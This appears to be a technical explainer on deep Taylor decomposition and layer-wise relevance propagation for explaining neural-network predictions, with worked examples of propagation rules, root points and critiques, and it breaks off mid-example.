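# Choosing between explanation methods: deep Taylor decomposition and its theoretical limits

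## What attribution methods compute and how relevance is passed back

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) is a framework for explaining single predictions of a neural network. If a network classifies a photograph as showing a rooster, DTD gives each pixel a score for how much it contributed to that classification. It computes the scores by passing the network's output back through the layers, with each neuron dividing its portion among the neurons that fed it. Methods that work this way are called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP came first, and its inventors chose the rules for dividing the output largely by judgement. DTD followed in 2015 as an attempt to derive such rules mathematically. Researchers still disagree about whether it succeeded and about how to choose among the available rules for a particular network.

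LRP is one of several families of attribution methods. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that divides the credit for a single output among the features. For an image, these numbers can be displayed in colour as an image of the same shape, called a heatmap. Different methods often give different heatmaps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

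### The function to be explained

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. A neuron in such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$x_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the output, or activation, of neuron $i$ in the layer below, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias. With weights of 2 and −1 and no bias, inputs of 3 and 1 give an output of 5, while inputs of 1 and 3 give 0.

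The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For example, logits of 7 for "rooster" and 4 for "hen" become probabilities of about 95% and 5%. LRP normally explains the logit. A probability is a less convenient target because it also depends on the logits of every other class.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output changes at a constant rate with each input feature. A connected set of inputs that share one gradient is called a linear region. For the two-input neuron above, the inputs with $2x_1 > x_2$ form one linear region, with gradient (2, −1), and the inputs with $2x_1 < x_2$ form another, with gradient zero.

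The remaining tool is the first-order Taylor expansion, which estimates a function near a reference point $\tilde{x}$ from its value and its slope there:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x}) \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

For $f(x) = x^2$ and a reference point of 3, the estimate at 3.1 is 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. The expansion suits attribution because the sum has one term per feature, which can serve as that feature's score. This works well only if the function is zero or nearly zero at the reference point, since otherwise part of the output is not assigned to any feature, and only if the neglected higher-order terms are small. Those terms are zero inside a single linear region, but they can also matter a great deal. Samek, Arras and colleagues give the example $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$ in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional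 and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Near the origin, the two variables matter only jointly, which a sum of separate terms cannot express.

For a linear model the same chapter takes the obvious course. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the score of feature $i$ is its own summand, $R_i = w_i x_i$. The letter $R$ stands for relevance, the share of the explained output that a feature or a neuron receives. Note that the weight alone would be a poor score, because it is the same for every input, including inputs in which the feature is absent. Gradient×input carries this idea over to nonlinear models by putting the gradient in place of the weight:

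$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

At the input (3, 1), the two-input neuron's scores are 6 and −1, which sum to its output, 5. This property is called conservation: the scores sum to the output being explained. Adding a bias of −1 lowers the output to 4, but the two scores still sum to 5. For this reason, conservation usually holds only approximately in networks with biases.

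### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP in the journal PLoS ONE. The procedure begins at the output neuron, whose relevance is the output $f(x)$. Each neuron $j$ then sends a message $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ to every neuron $i$ that feeds it, under two conditions:

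$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Each neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above, and it passes exactly that amount to the layer below. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, and the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$. Bach and colleagues state explicitly that these conditions are constraints rather than an algorithm. Any way of setting the messages that satisfies them counts as LRP.

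They went on to propose specific rules. Let $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ be the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and let $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$ be the total that enters the ReLU. The simplest rule, which later authors named LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to contribution:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \, R_j$$

Under LRP-0, an input that supplied 60% of the total gets 60% of the relevance, and an input whose contribution has the opposite sign to the total gets relevance of the opposite sign. The bias absorbs a fraction $b_j / z_j$ of the relevance, or adds relevance if that fraction is negative. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 and gradient×input give identical heatmaps.

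The weakness of LRP-0 is the division. Suppose that a neuron receives contributions of 100 and −99.9, so that $z_j = 0.1$, and has a relevance of 1 to pass on. LRP-0 sends 1,000 to one input and −999 to the other. LRP-ε dampens such cases with a constant $\varepsilon \geq 0$ in the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

where $\text{sign}(z_j)$ is 1 if $z_j$ is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the two messages shrink to about 91 and −91. The price is that relevance leaks away, in this case about nine tenths of it.

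The αβ-rule avoids that leak by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \alpha R_j \cdot \big( z_{ij}^+ / z_j^+ \big) \; + \; \beta R_j \cdot \big( z_{ij}^- / z_j^- \big), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

The symbol $z_{ij}^+$ stands for $z_{ij}$ where it is positive and for zero elsewhere, $z_{ij}^-$ is the corresponding negative part, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the sums of these parts over all inputs, with the bias included on whichever side its sign puts it. The constants α and β set the weight of evidence for and against. Bach and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1 in their experiments on photographs. (Later papers, including the chapter by Samek and colleagues, put a minus sign before β and require α − β = 1, so the same setting appears there as α = 2, β = 1.)

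Even the two-input neuron shows how much the choice matters. Its inputs are 3 and 1, their contributions are 6 and −1, and it has a relevance of 5 to distribute.

| Rule | Score of input 1 | Score of input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 5 | −0.83 | 4.17 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Three of the four rows conserve relevance exactly, but the second input receives zero relevance in one of them and cancels half of the first input's contribution in another.

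Bach and colleagues applied LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, and the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = −1, to a pre-trained network that classifies photographs into 1,000 categories. The small ε gave the most detailed heatmaps with the most negative relevance, and the large ε gave coarser ones with less negative relevance. They argued that ε mainly suppresses neurons whose positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, and that these neurons probably produce much of the negative relevance. They called this argument qualitative and had checked it on a small number of images. Under the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = −1, each neuron's negative messages total half its positive ones (ignoring biases), whatever the network has learned. A lack of counter-evidence in a heatmap may therefore be a property of the rule.

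In their discussion, Bach and colleagues acknowledged the "heuristic nature" of their rules and left open whether there is an analytical justification for making messages proportional to contributions.

### Why conservation does not select a heatmap

Conservation, even with another condition or two, is far from enough to determine a single sensible set of scores. In Bach and colleagues' counterexample for a linear classifier, the features share the output in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. Applied to the two-input neuron, this rule gives scores of about 4.3 and 0.7. They sum to 5, but the input that lowered the output now appears to have raised it.

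Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, made the point more starkly in the paper that introduced DTD. They call a heatmap consistent if it conserves relevance and contains no negative scores, and they then write down two heatmaps that are consistent for every non-negative function $f$ and every image of $d$ pixels. One spreads the output evenly:

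$$R_p = \frac{f(x)}{d} \quad \text{for every pixel } p$$

The other assigns all of $f(x)$ to the first pixel and zero to the rest. Neither contains any information about which parts of the image the network used. LRP-0, on the other hand, fails the definition as soon as it produces a single negative score, so consistency admits two useless heatmaps and excludes a reasonable one. (It also presumes that an image holds no evidence against the class, which Montavon and colleagues acknowledge.)

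Adding further conditions does not obviously help. Bach and colleagues suggested an ordering constraint: an input with a larger positive contribution must not receive a smaller share of a neuron's positive relevance. But a rule that gives every input an equal share satisfies this constraint. Montavon and colleagues doubted that anyone could list all the properties that make a heatmap meaningful. They thought the meaning has to come implicitly from the choice of algorithm, with consistency as a check on it, which moves the difficulty to making that choice.

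Two kinds of experiment that recur in the literature can help with this choice. One is the perturbation test, which removes or alters the highest-scoring features first and records how the output changes. The faster the output falls, the better the heatmap has identified the features the network relied on.

Bach and colleagues ran a version of this test on handwritten digits, inverting pixels in order of relevance. Inverting the top-scored pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8, because the network had counted the blank area on the left of the digit as evidence for a 3. Comparing the scores with the digit's outline would have marked those blank pixels as errors. The test works well on digits because almost every pixel is black or white, but a pixel in a photograph has no natural opposite. Bach and colleagues point out that a grey patch that hides a flower will not hide a grey road. *Evaluating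 the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to regions of colour images, but the result can still depend on what replaces the removed region.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the randomisation test, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and compares the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmap barely changes, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. It is less clear how much change to expect. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) presents evidence that some activation statistics persist when only the upper layers are randomised. If so, a faithful heatmap may keep part of its shape.

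Both useless heatmaps fail these tests. The even one ranks no pixel above any other, removing one corner pixel will rarely affect the output, and scrambling the weights changes neither pattern except in overall scale. Using the tests to choose between, say, the first and third rows of the table above is much harder, and opinions differ on that choice.

One view is that a Taylor expansion at each neuron, around a root point where that neuron's relevance is zero, provides the missing justification and yields a suitable rule for each type of input. A second view is that the root point can be chosen so freely that the framework does not determine the explanation. A third is that the root point should be chosen using the data, because the weights alone are not enough to separate the part of the input that carries the signal from the part that the network cancels. A fourth is that one should set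 axioms that an attribution must satisfy and a measure of its approximation error, then pick the method that does best by these standards. The fifth, common among people who use LRP in practice, is that one should assign different rules to different layers and choose them by testing on the network at hand.

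## The case for deriving propagation rules from Taylor expansions

Montavon and colleagues begin with functions that are easy to explain, whose output is a sum of separate terms, one per pixel: $f(x) = \sum_p \sigma_p(x_p)$. Each pixel's term is its score. If every pixel also has a deactivated state, where its term is zero, the score is how much the output would fall if that pixel alone were deactivated. A neural network's output does not split up this way, so DTD uses Taylor expansions to produce the split. A root point replaces the deactivated state, so a score still measures the change in output from one specific input to another.

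### Why one expansion of the whole network fails

The direct approach is to expand the entire network $f$ around a root point $\tilde{x}$, where $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, and use each pixel's first-order term as its score.

Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. The root point is the same photograph with the building blurred, so the difference $x - \tilde{x}$ contains only the building. The gradient at the root point measures how strongly the class score responds to each pixel, and multiplying it by the difference identifies the pixels that account for the detection. A good root point removes whatever made the output positive and changes as little else as possible. The obvious candidate is the nearest root, the point $\xi$ that minimises $\|\xi - x\|^2$ subject to $f(\xi) = 0$.

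Finding the nearest root of a large network requires evaluating the network many times, and because the problem is not convex, the search may never find the right point. Even when it does, tiny, well-chosen changes to an image can alter a large network's output, so the root often looks identical to the original photograph and the difference between the two does not show the building. The expansion also discards the higher-order terms between $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, so the scores need not add up to the output.

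Samek and colleagues add two reasons. First, the gradient of a deep ReLU network changes erratically between neighbouring inputs, an effect known as shattered gradients, so a heatmap built on a single gradient is noisy. Second, a prediction combines fine detail with the overall layout of the image, and no single linear function can capture both.

One can avoid the search by choosing a distant root point or a very close reference point, but neither works well. In a ReLU network without biases, the shrunken image $\delta x$ lies in the same linear region as $x$ for every positive $\delta$, so the Taylor expansion at $\delta x$ is exact. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the scores conserve relevance and become gradient×input. Samek and colleagues object that this reference point is usually so far from the image that it introduces spurious negative scores. A reference point an infinitesimal step from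 $x$ gives scores proportional to the squared derivatives, a method called sensitivity analysis. Nearly all of the output then stays in the term $f(\tilde{x})$, which is not attributed to any pixel.

### The general rule for one neuron

DTD therefore expands each neuron separately. A ReLU neuron is linear wherever it is active, so a first-order expansion has no remainder there, and the neuron's roots lie on a plane with a known equation. In *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016) say they start from a decomposition they regard as correct for a single neuron, then add constraints on the input and further layers, departing from that decomposition as little as they can.

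The derivation starts with a network that has one layer of ReLU neurons $x_j$ with no positive biases and an output that sums them, $x_k = \sum_j x_j$.

The output's relevance is $R_k = x_k$. Dividing it among the neurons $x_j$ requires a root point, where $\sum_j \tilde{x}_j = 0$. Since ReLU activations cannot be negative, the only root point has every $\tilde{x}_j$ equal to zero, so this step requires no choice of root point. The slope of the sum with respect to each $x_j$ is 1, so each neuron receives its own activation as relevance, $R_j = x_j$.

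The step from the neurons to the inputs is different, because an active neuron generally has infinitely many roots. Its relevance as a function of the inputs is

$$R_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

If $R_j$ is zero, there is nothing to distribute. If it is positive, one picks a search direction with components $v_{ij}$ and moves along it from the actual input, $\tilde{x}_i = x_i + t \, v_{ij}$, until the neuron's total reaches zero. Solving $\sum_i \tilde{x}_i w_{ij} + b_j = 0$ for $t$ gives the distance travelled in each coordinate:

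$$x_i - \tilde{x}_i = \frac{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j} + b_j}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'j} w_{i'j}} \, v_{ij}$$

The numerator of the fraction is $R_j$. Multiplying by the slope $w_{ij}$ gives the message from neuron $j$ to input $i$, and adding up the messages from all neurons gives the general rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j} v_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

(The ReLU has a kink exactly at the root, where the slope is undefined. The derivation uses the slope on the active side, and the 2016 summary places the root point just inside the active region, where the output is nearly zero.)

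The length of the search direction cancels, so only its orientation matters. The bias also cancels, because it affects the distance to the root but not how relevance is divided among the inputs. The shares always sum to one, so every search direction that leads to a root conserves relevance exactly, even in a neuron with a bias. LRP-0, by contrast, loses or gains relevance through the bias.

The rest of the derivation depends on the direction in which one searches for the root point. The 2016 summary calls the root point a "degree of freedom", and *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) still lists choosing it as one of two core design choices in DTD, along with how to redistribute the bias.

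### Three input domains and their rules

Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice of root point by requiring it to be an input the neuron could actually receive. They consider three input domains.

If the inputs can be any real numbers, every root is admissible and one can take the nearest. The shortest way to the plane follows the weights, so $v_{ij} = w_{ij}$, which gives the w²-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2} \, R_j$$

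The shares do not depend on the input $x_i$, so a given neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions for every image. Two images get different heatmaps only because different neurons are relevant.

Neurons in the hidden layers receive the outputs of other ReLU neurons, which are never negative, and here the nearest root can be inadmissible. Take a neuron with inputs 3 and 1, weights 1 and 1, and no bias. Its nearest root is (1, −1), and no ReLU neuron outputs −1. Finding the nearest non-negative root would mean solving an optimisation problem, so Montavon and colleagues fix a direction that is certain to work. They reduce every input with a positive weight towards zero and leave the others alone, which means that $v_{ij} = x_i$ where $w_{ij}$ is positive and $v_{ij} = 0$ elsewhere. By the end of this path, only inhibiting inputs and a non-positive bias remain. The neuron must be off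 by then, so the path has reached a root. The result is the z⁺-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} \, R_j$$

where $w_{ij}^+$ is the positive part of the weight. For non-negative inputs and non-positive biases, it coincides with the αβ-rule at α = 1 and β = 0. This is perhaps the best argument for DTD as a theory of LRP, since a setting that Bach and colleagues could only have picked by judgement now follows from a domain and a direction.

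Pixels usually lie between a lowest value $l_i \leq 0$ and a highest value $h_i \geq 0$. For this box, the search direction runs from the actual image towards the image that activates the neuron least, which has $l_i$ wherever the weight is positive and $h_i$ wherever it is negative. This gives the zᴮ-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \big( x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^- \big)} \, R_j$$

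where $w_{ij}^-$ is the negative part of the weight. Under this rule, a black pixel can earn relevance if a white pixel in its place would have inhibited the neuron. The blank area to the left of a handwritten 3 is a case of this kind.

Each rule comes with a proposition about the one-layer network. Provided that no bias is positive:

- the w²-rule gives a consistent heatmap for every real-valued input;
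- the z⁺-rule gives a consistent heatmap for every input without negative components;
- the zᴮ-rule gives a consistent heatmap for every input inside the box.

Each rule is conservative because its shares sum to one, and positive because no share is negative. For the zᴮ-rule, the shares are non-negative because the numerator can be written as $(x_i - l_i) \, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i) \, w_{ij}^-$. Inside the box, the first product multiplies two non-negative numbers and the second multiplies two non-positive ones, so neither is negative. If the denominator is zero, no input contributes positively. The bias does not either, so the neuron is inactive and has no relevance to pass on.

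The rules can fail when their conditions are not met. A neuron with inputs of 3 and 1, weights of 1 and −1, and a bias of +2 outputs 4. The z⁺-rule's path reduces the first input to zero, but the total is then −1 + 2 = 1, so the neuron is still active and the path contains no root. Under the zᴮ-rule, a pixel with a negative weight receives a negative score if its value exceeds $h_i$, the upper limit of the box.

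The propositions support these particular rules less than they may appear to. Their proofs use the shares being non-negative and summing to one, which would also be true if every input received an equal share. Any further justification for the w²-, z⁺- and zᴮ-rules has to come from their root points.

### One neuron and its possible explanations

The smallest case that shows the freedom in choosing a root point has two inputs. Let $x = (3, 1)$, $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, so that the neuron outputs 2. The output is zero whenever the two inputs are equal, so every root has the form $(c, c)$. The expansion around such a point gives the scores

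$$(R_1, R_2) = (3 - c, \; c - 1)$$

which sum to 2 for every $c$. Each propagation rule amounts to a value of $c$. This also holds for LRP-0, whose search direction is the input itself, and for the γ-rule, a later addition to LRP that favours positive weights by a factor $\gamma$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i \, (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} \, (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)} \, R_j$$

(With a bias, the γ-rule in the chapter by Samek and colleagues has a corresponding bias term in the denominator.)

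| Rule | Root point | Scores | Distance from (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | (3, −1) | 3.2 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | (2.4, −0.4) | 2.4 |
| z⁺-rule | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2.0 |
| w²-rule | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| zᴮ-rule on [0, 4] | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |

All of these scores are correct for the neuron, but they come from different comparisons. Compared with (0, 0), the first input raised the output by 3 and the second lowered it by 1. Compared with (2, 2), the first input is higher by 1 and the second is lower by 1, and each difference raised the output by 1. The choice of $c$ alone determines whether the second input counts as evidence against, evidence in favour or neither.

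Consistency does little to determine how the output should be divided between the inputs. Both scores are non-negative for every $c$ from 1 to 3, and over that range they run from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Consistency therefore permits every division in which neither input gets a negative score, including the one that gives all the credit to the inhibiting input. Montavon and colleagues write that "there may be multiple heatmapping techniques that satisfy a particular definition". Their summary table lists a "unique solution" for the DTD rules, but this means that each rule, once chosen, produces one answer without a search.

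Always choosing the nearest admissible root would select (2, 2) for this neuron, even in a hidden layer, since (2, 2) has no negative component. The z⁺-rule selects (1, 1) instead. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge in the 2016 summary that the z⁺ direction "is not necessarily optimal", and they use it because it is guaranteed to find a root inside the domain. So DTD applies this rule to almost every layer of a deep network partly for convenience.

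The zᴮ-rule has a different weakness, which is that its scores depend on the declared range of the inputs. If the box is [0, 10] instead of [0, 4], the same neuron with the same input has its root at (2.5, 2.5) and scores of (0.5, 1.5). The range is known for raw pixels but less obvious for measurements that have no natural maximum. Knowing which inputs actually occur together could narrow down $c$ further, but that requires a model of the data, which DTD does not include.

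Samek and colleagues use root points to judge existing rules instead of deriving new ones. They attribute the noisy heatmaps of LRP-0 to a root point at the origin, far from the data. The reference point of LRP-ε lies closer, at (1, 0.33) in this example when ε = 1. This point is not a root because the neuron still outputs 0.67 there, and LRP-ε leaves that third of the original output undistributed. Their chapter lists LRP-0, LRP-ε and the γ-rule as compatible with DTD because the reference points of all three have no negative components when the activations have none. It excludes the αβ-rule except at α = 1 and β = 0. In the example, the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = −1 gives scores of (4, −2), which would require a root at (−1, −1), an input that a layer of ReLU neurons cannot produce.

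### From one layer to many

In the one-layer network, a neuron's relevance equals its activation, which is a known function of the inputs. In a deeper network, the relevance $R_k$ of a hidden neuron depends on the activations below it and on everything above it. Expanding $R_k$ therefore requires first writing it as a function of the activations in the layer below. Montavon and colleagues call such a function a relevance model and propose two versions, both built to resemble the one-layer network so that the rules already derived still apply.

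The min-max relevance model learns this function from data. For each neuron $k$, it has its own small ReLU layer:

$$y_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i u_{ij} + a_j\Big), \qquad \hat{R}_k = \sum_j y_j, \qquad a_j = \min\Big(0, \sum_l R_l u_{lj} + e_j\Big)$$

The index $l$ runs over the neurons of the layer above, and training sets the weights $u$ and the constants $e_j$. The term $a_j$ acts as a bias that is never positive, as the propositions require. It also adds context from the layer above, becoming strongly negative and switching $y_j$ off if none of the relevant neurons there match the feature that $y_j$ detects. Because $a_j$ depends only weakly on the activations $x_i$, Montavon and colleagues ignore that dependence and apply the w²-, z⁺- or zᴮ-rule with $u_{ij}$ in place of $w_{ij}$.

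Training minimises the mean of $(\hat{R}_k - R_k)^2$ over the data, so relevance is conserved only up to the model's fitting error. That error is averaged over many images, but a heatmap explains only one. A model that is exact on 99 images and wrong by 10 on the hundredth has a mean squared error of 1, and anyone who wants to explain the hundredth image gets no warning. A large network may also take weeks to train, and few people would want to train additional models to explain it.

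The training-free relevance model removes the additional training. Assume that the z⁺-rule has already distributed relevance from the layer above, and let $s_l = \sum_m x_m w_{ml}^+$ be the sum of the positive contributions to neuron $l$ in that layer. Neuron $k$ then has

$$R_k = x_k \cdot d_k, \qquad d_k = \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+}{s_l} \, R_l$$

The activation comes out of the sum as a factor. If $x_k$ pools several ReLU neurons $x_j$, for instance by taking their maximum, one can also write $x_k = \rho_k \sum_j x_j$, where $\rho_k$ is the ratio of the pooled value to the plain sum. Altogether:

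$$R_k = \Big(\sum_j x_j\Big) \cdot \rho_k \cdot d_k$$

The first factor is exactly the output of the one-layer network. The approximation treats the pooling ratio $\rho_k$ and the top-down term $d_k$ as constant when the activations $x_j$ change, so the relevance is this output multiplied by a constant, and the general rule still applies. The pool divides its relevance in proportion to activation, $R_j = R_k \, x_j / \sum_{j'} x_{j'}$, and one of the three rules redistributes each share to the layer below.

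Montavon and colleagues defend the two constants separately. The pooling ratio stays the same if all activations in the pool grow by the same factor or if they swap values. In a large pool, independent fluctuations resemble such swaps, but in a small pool the ratio is less stable. Under max-pooling with activations of 4 and 2, the formula gives a third of the relevance to the second neuron, although switching that neuron off would leave the pooled value at 4.

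They argue that $x_k$ affects the top-down term $d_k$ most directly through the sums in the denominators, where it is one activation among many. If neuron $k$ supplies 1% of each sum, raising $x_k$ by 10% lowers $d_k$ by about 0.1%. If it supplies half of each sum, the same increase lowers $d_k$ by about 5%. This calculation holds the upper layer's relevances $R_l$ fixed, though they also depend on the activations below. Critics have since objected to treating the whole term as a constant.

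The 2016 summary presents the argument as an induction. At the output neuron, relevance equals activation, or activation times a constant of 1. If relevance in one layer is activation times a constant, the z⁺-rule makes relevance in the layer below activation times an approximate constant. This step repeats down to the input.

This induction also explains why every layer except the first has to use the z⁺-rule. The induction works only if the rule keeps the neuron's activation as a factor in its relevance. The w²-rule does not, because its shares contain no activations. It can therefore send relevance to a hidden neuron that is switched off, but the relevance model assigns such a neuron zero relevance, which leaves nothing to expand. The zᴮ-rule fails similarly because its additive terms remain when the activation is zero. Both rules can be used in the first layer because no further expansion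 follows. Samek and colleagues later extended the argument to LRP-0, LRP-ε and the γ-rule, which also keep the activation as a factor, but these rules can produce negative scores and so are not consistent.

The device is still used beyond ordinary ReLU networks. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) applies it to classifiers that compare an input with stored examples. The relevance of a pair of stored examples is a complicated function of the input, and the method approximates it with a linear function times a factor it treats as locally constant. According to the paper, the approximation is especially accurate when one pair dominates all the others.

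### The experiments of 2015

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Montavon and colleagues placed two digits side by side in an image of 28 × 56 pixels and trained a network to detect whether one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. In images with such a digit, the other was a distractor between 4 and 9. The target output was 100 if such a digit was present and 0 if not, so that every positive image would have about the same amount of relevance to distribute. They kept all biases at or below zero throughout training to satisfy the theory.

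The first experiment used a network with a single layer of 400 ReLU neurons to compare four methods: sensitivity analysis, expansion of the whole network around its nearest root, DTD with the w²-rule, and DTD with the zᴮ-rule. The whole-network expansion did not require an exact root, so it used the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value.

All four methods put most of the relevance on the correct digit. Sensitivity analysis also marked the border of the image, which contains no information. The whole-network expansion picked out few pixels and lost a large fraction of the relevance. DTD conserved relevance and produced no negative scores under either rule, as the propositions imply. The w²-rule's heatmaps were blurred and did not quite line up with the digits, as expected from a rule whose shares ignore the pixel values. The zᴮ-rule's heatmaps were also blurred,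 but they covered the whole digit and lined up with it.

A second network had two layers of 400 ReLU neurons each, with the first layer summed in groups of four into 100 units. The comparison on this network included both relevance models, with the z⁺-rule in the upper layer and the zᴮ-rule at the pixels. The whole-network expansion now placed spurious relevance on the distractor and again lost much of the total relevance. The min-max model nearly conserved relevance, the training-free model conserved it fully, and neither produced negative scores. The two models gave heatmaps of similar quality. Montavon and colleagues took this as a sign that the constant-term approximation is valid in practice.

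That conclusion rests on a fairly narrow test. The network pooled its neurons by adding them up, which makes the pooling ratio exactly 1, so only the top-down term was an approximation. The training-free model would conserve relevance fully even if the top-down term were far from constant, because every layer's shares sum to one. The resemblance to the min-max heatmaps is more informative, because the min-max model had learned to predict relevance from data, but the heatmaps were compared only by eye and on one small network.

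Montavon and colleagues then applied the training-free model to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two large image classifiers of the time, trained to recognise the categories of the 2012 and 2014 ImageNet competitions. They left the networks unchanged and used the zᴮ-rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule in all the others. The whole-network expansion required too much computation for networks of this size.

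The DTD heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, the flame above matchsticks and both frogs in a picture of two, and they assigned little relevance to the wood grain behind the matches. Sensitivity analysis gave one frog much more weight than the other. In cluttered scenes, such as a scooter in a busy street or overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour, DTD assigned a good deal of relevance to the background. GoogleNet, the more accurate network, had the sharper heatmaps.

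These networks did not meet the conditions of the propositions. Some of their biases were positive, and Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra neuron by adding it to the denominator of the z⁺- and zᴮ-rules. These extra neurons absorb relevance, which then never reaches the pixels. The networks also contained normalisation layers, which the backward pass skipped. The paper includes no perturbation test and refers readers to earlier experiments by Samek, Binder and colleagues on similar methods, so its evidence on large networks consists of heatmaps that look right. A heatmap that outlines the object is reassuring, but it could still miss what the network relied on.

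The preprint's supplement compares DTD with LRP on the same networks, with mixed results. DTD's heatmaps looked similar across models and datasets without any tuning, whereas the best LRP settings varied. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = −1 (in the sign convention of Bach and colleagues) worked well on CaffeNet, but its heatmaps were too sparse on GoogleNet and contained a lot of negative relevance on MNIST. However, the LRP heatmaps were sharper, assigned very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image and showed less of the grid patterns that convolutional networks leave in heatmaps. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged that LRP was better on these points and left the explanation to future work. Four years later, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) still presented DTD as the theoretical justification of LRP but treated the choice of rule for each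 layer as a separate question.

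## The case that the framework does not determine the explanation

Montavon and colleagues obtained their rules for deep networks by treating each neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant. In *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) applied Taylor's theorem at every layer without that approximation. They concluded that DTD either reduces to gradient×input or permits virtually any heatmap, depending on how the root points vary with the input. They were trying to explain a finding from *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) that the heatmaps of DTD and several related methods do not depend on the parameters of a network's later layers.

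### Expansions within one linear region

In the exact version of DTD, the relevance $R_j$ of a neuron is a function of the activations $a$ in the layer below, and this function involves every layer above. The relevance of neuron $i$ in the layer below comes from expanding each of these functions around its own root point $\tilde{a}^{(j)}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i}\big(\tilde{a}^{(j)}\big) \cdot \big(a_i - \tilde{a}_i^{(j)}\big)$$

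The recursion starts with the explained logit and ends at the input. Sixt and Landgraf chose this general formula so that their results would cover every propagation rule and not depend on any one approximation.

A first-order expansion of a piecewise linear function is exact only if the root point and the actual input share a gradient. For the neuron $[x_1 - x_2]^+$, where $[\cdot]^+$ means that negative values become zero, the output at (3, 1) is 2. Expanding around (0, 2), where the neuron is off and its slope is zero, gives an estimate of 0. Sixt and Landgraf therefore call a root point admissible only if it has the same gradient as the input and so does every point on the way there. (They count the edge of a region as part of it, as DTD does when it uses the slope on the active side.)

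Their first proposition is that the admissible region of a relevance function is never larger than the linear region of the network above it. The proof works backwards from the output, where the relevance is the logit itself, so the two regions coincide. One layer down, a neuron's relevance is the logit's slope times a distance from the root point. If the activations cross into another linear region, that slope jumps, and the relevance function changes with it. The same reasoning applies at each further layer.

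Montavon and colleagues split the network into layers partly to avoid the problems of a single Taylor expansion. If the exact recursion has to stay in the input's linear region, the split gives no extra freedom in choosing root points.

A small network makes this concrete. Its input is $x = (3, 1)$, it has two hidden neurons and no biases, and its output is a weighted sum:

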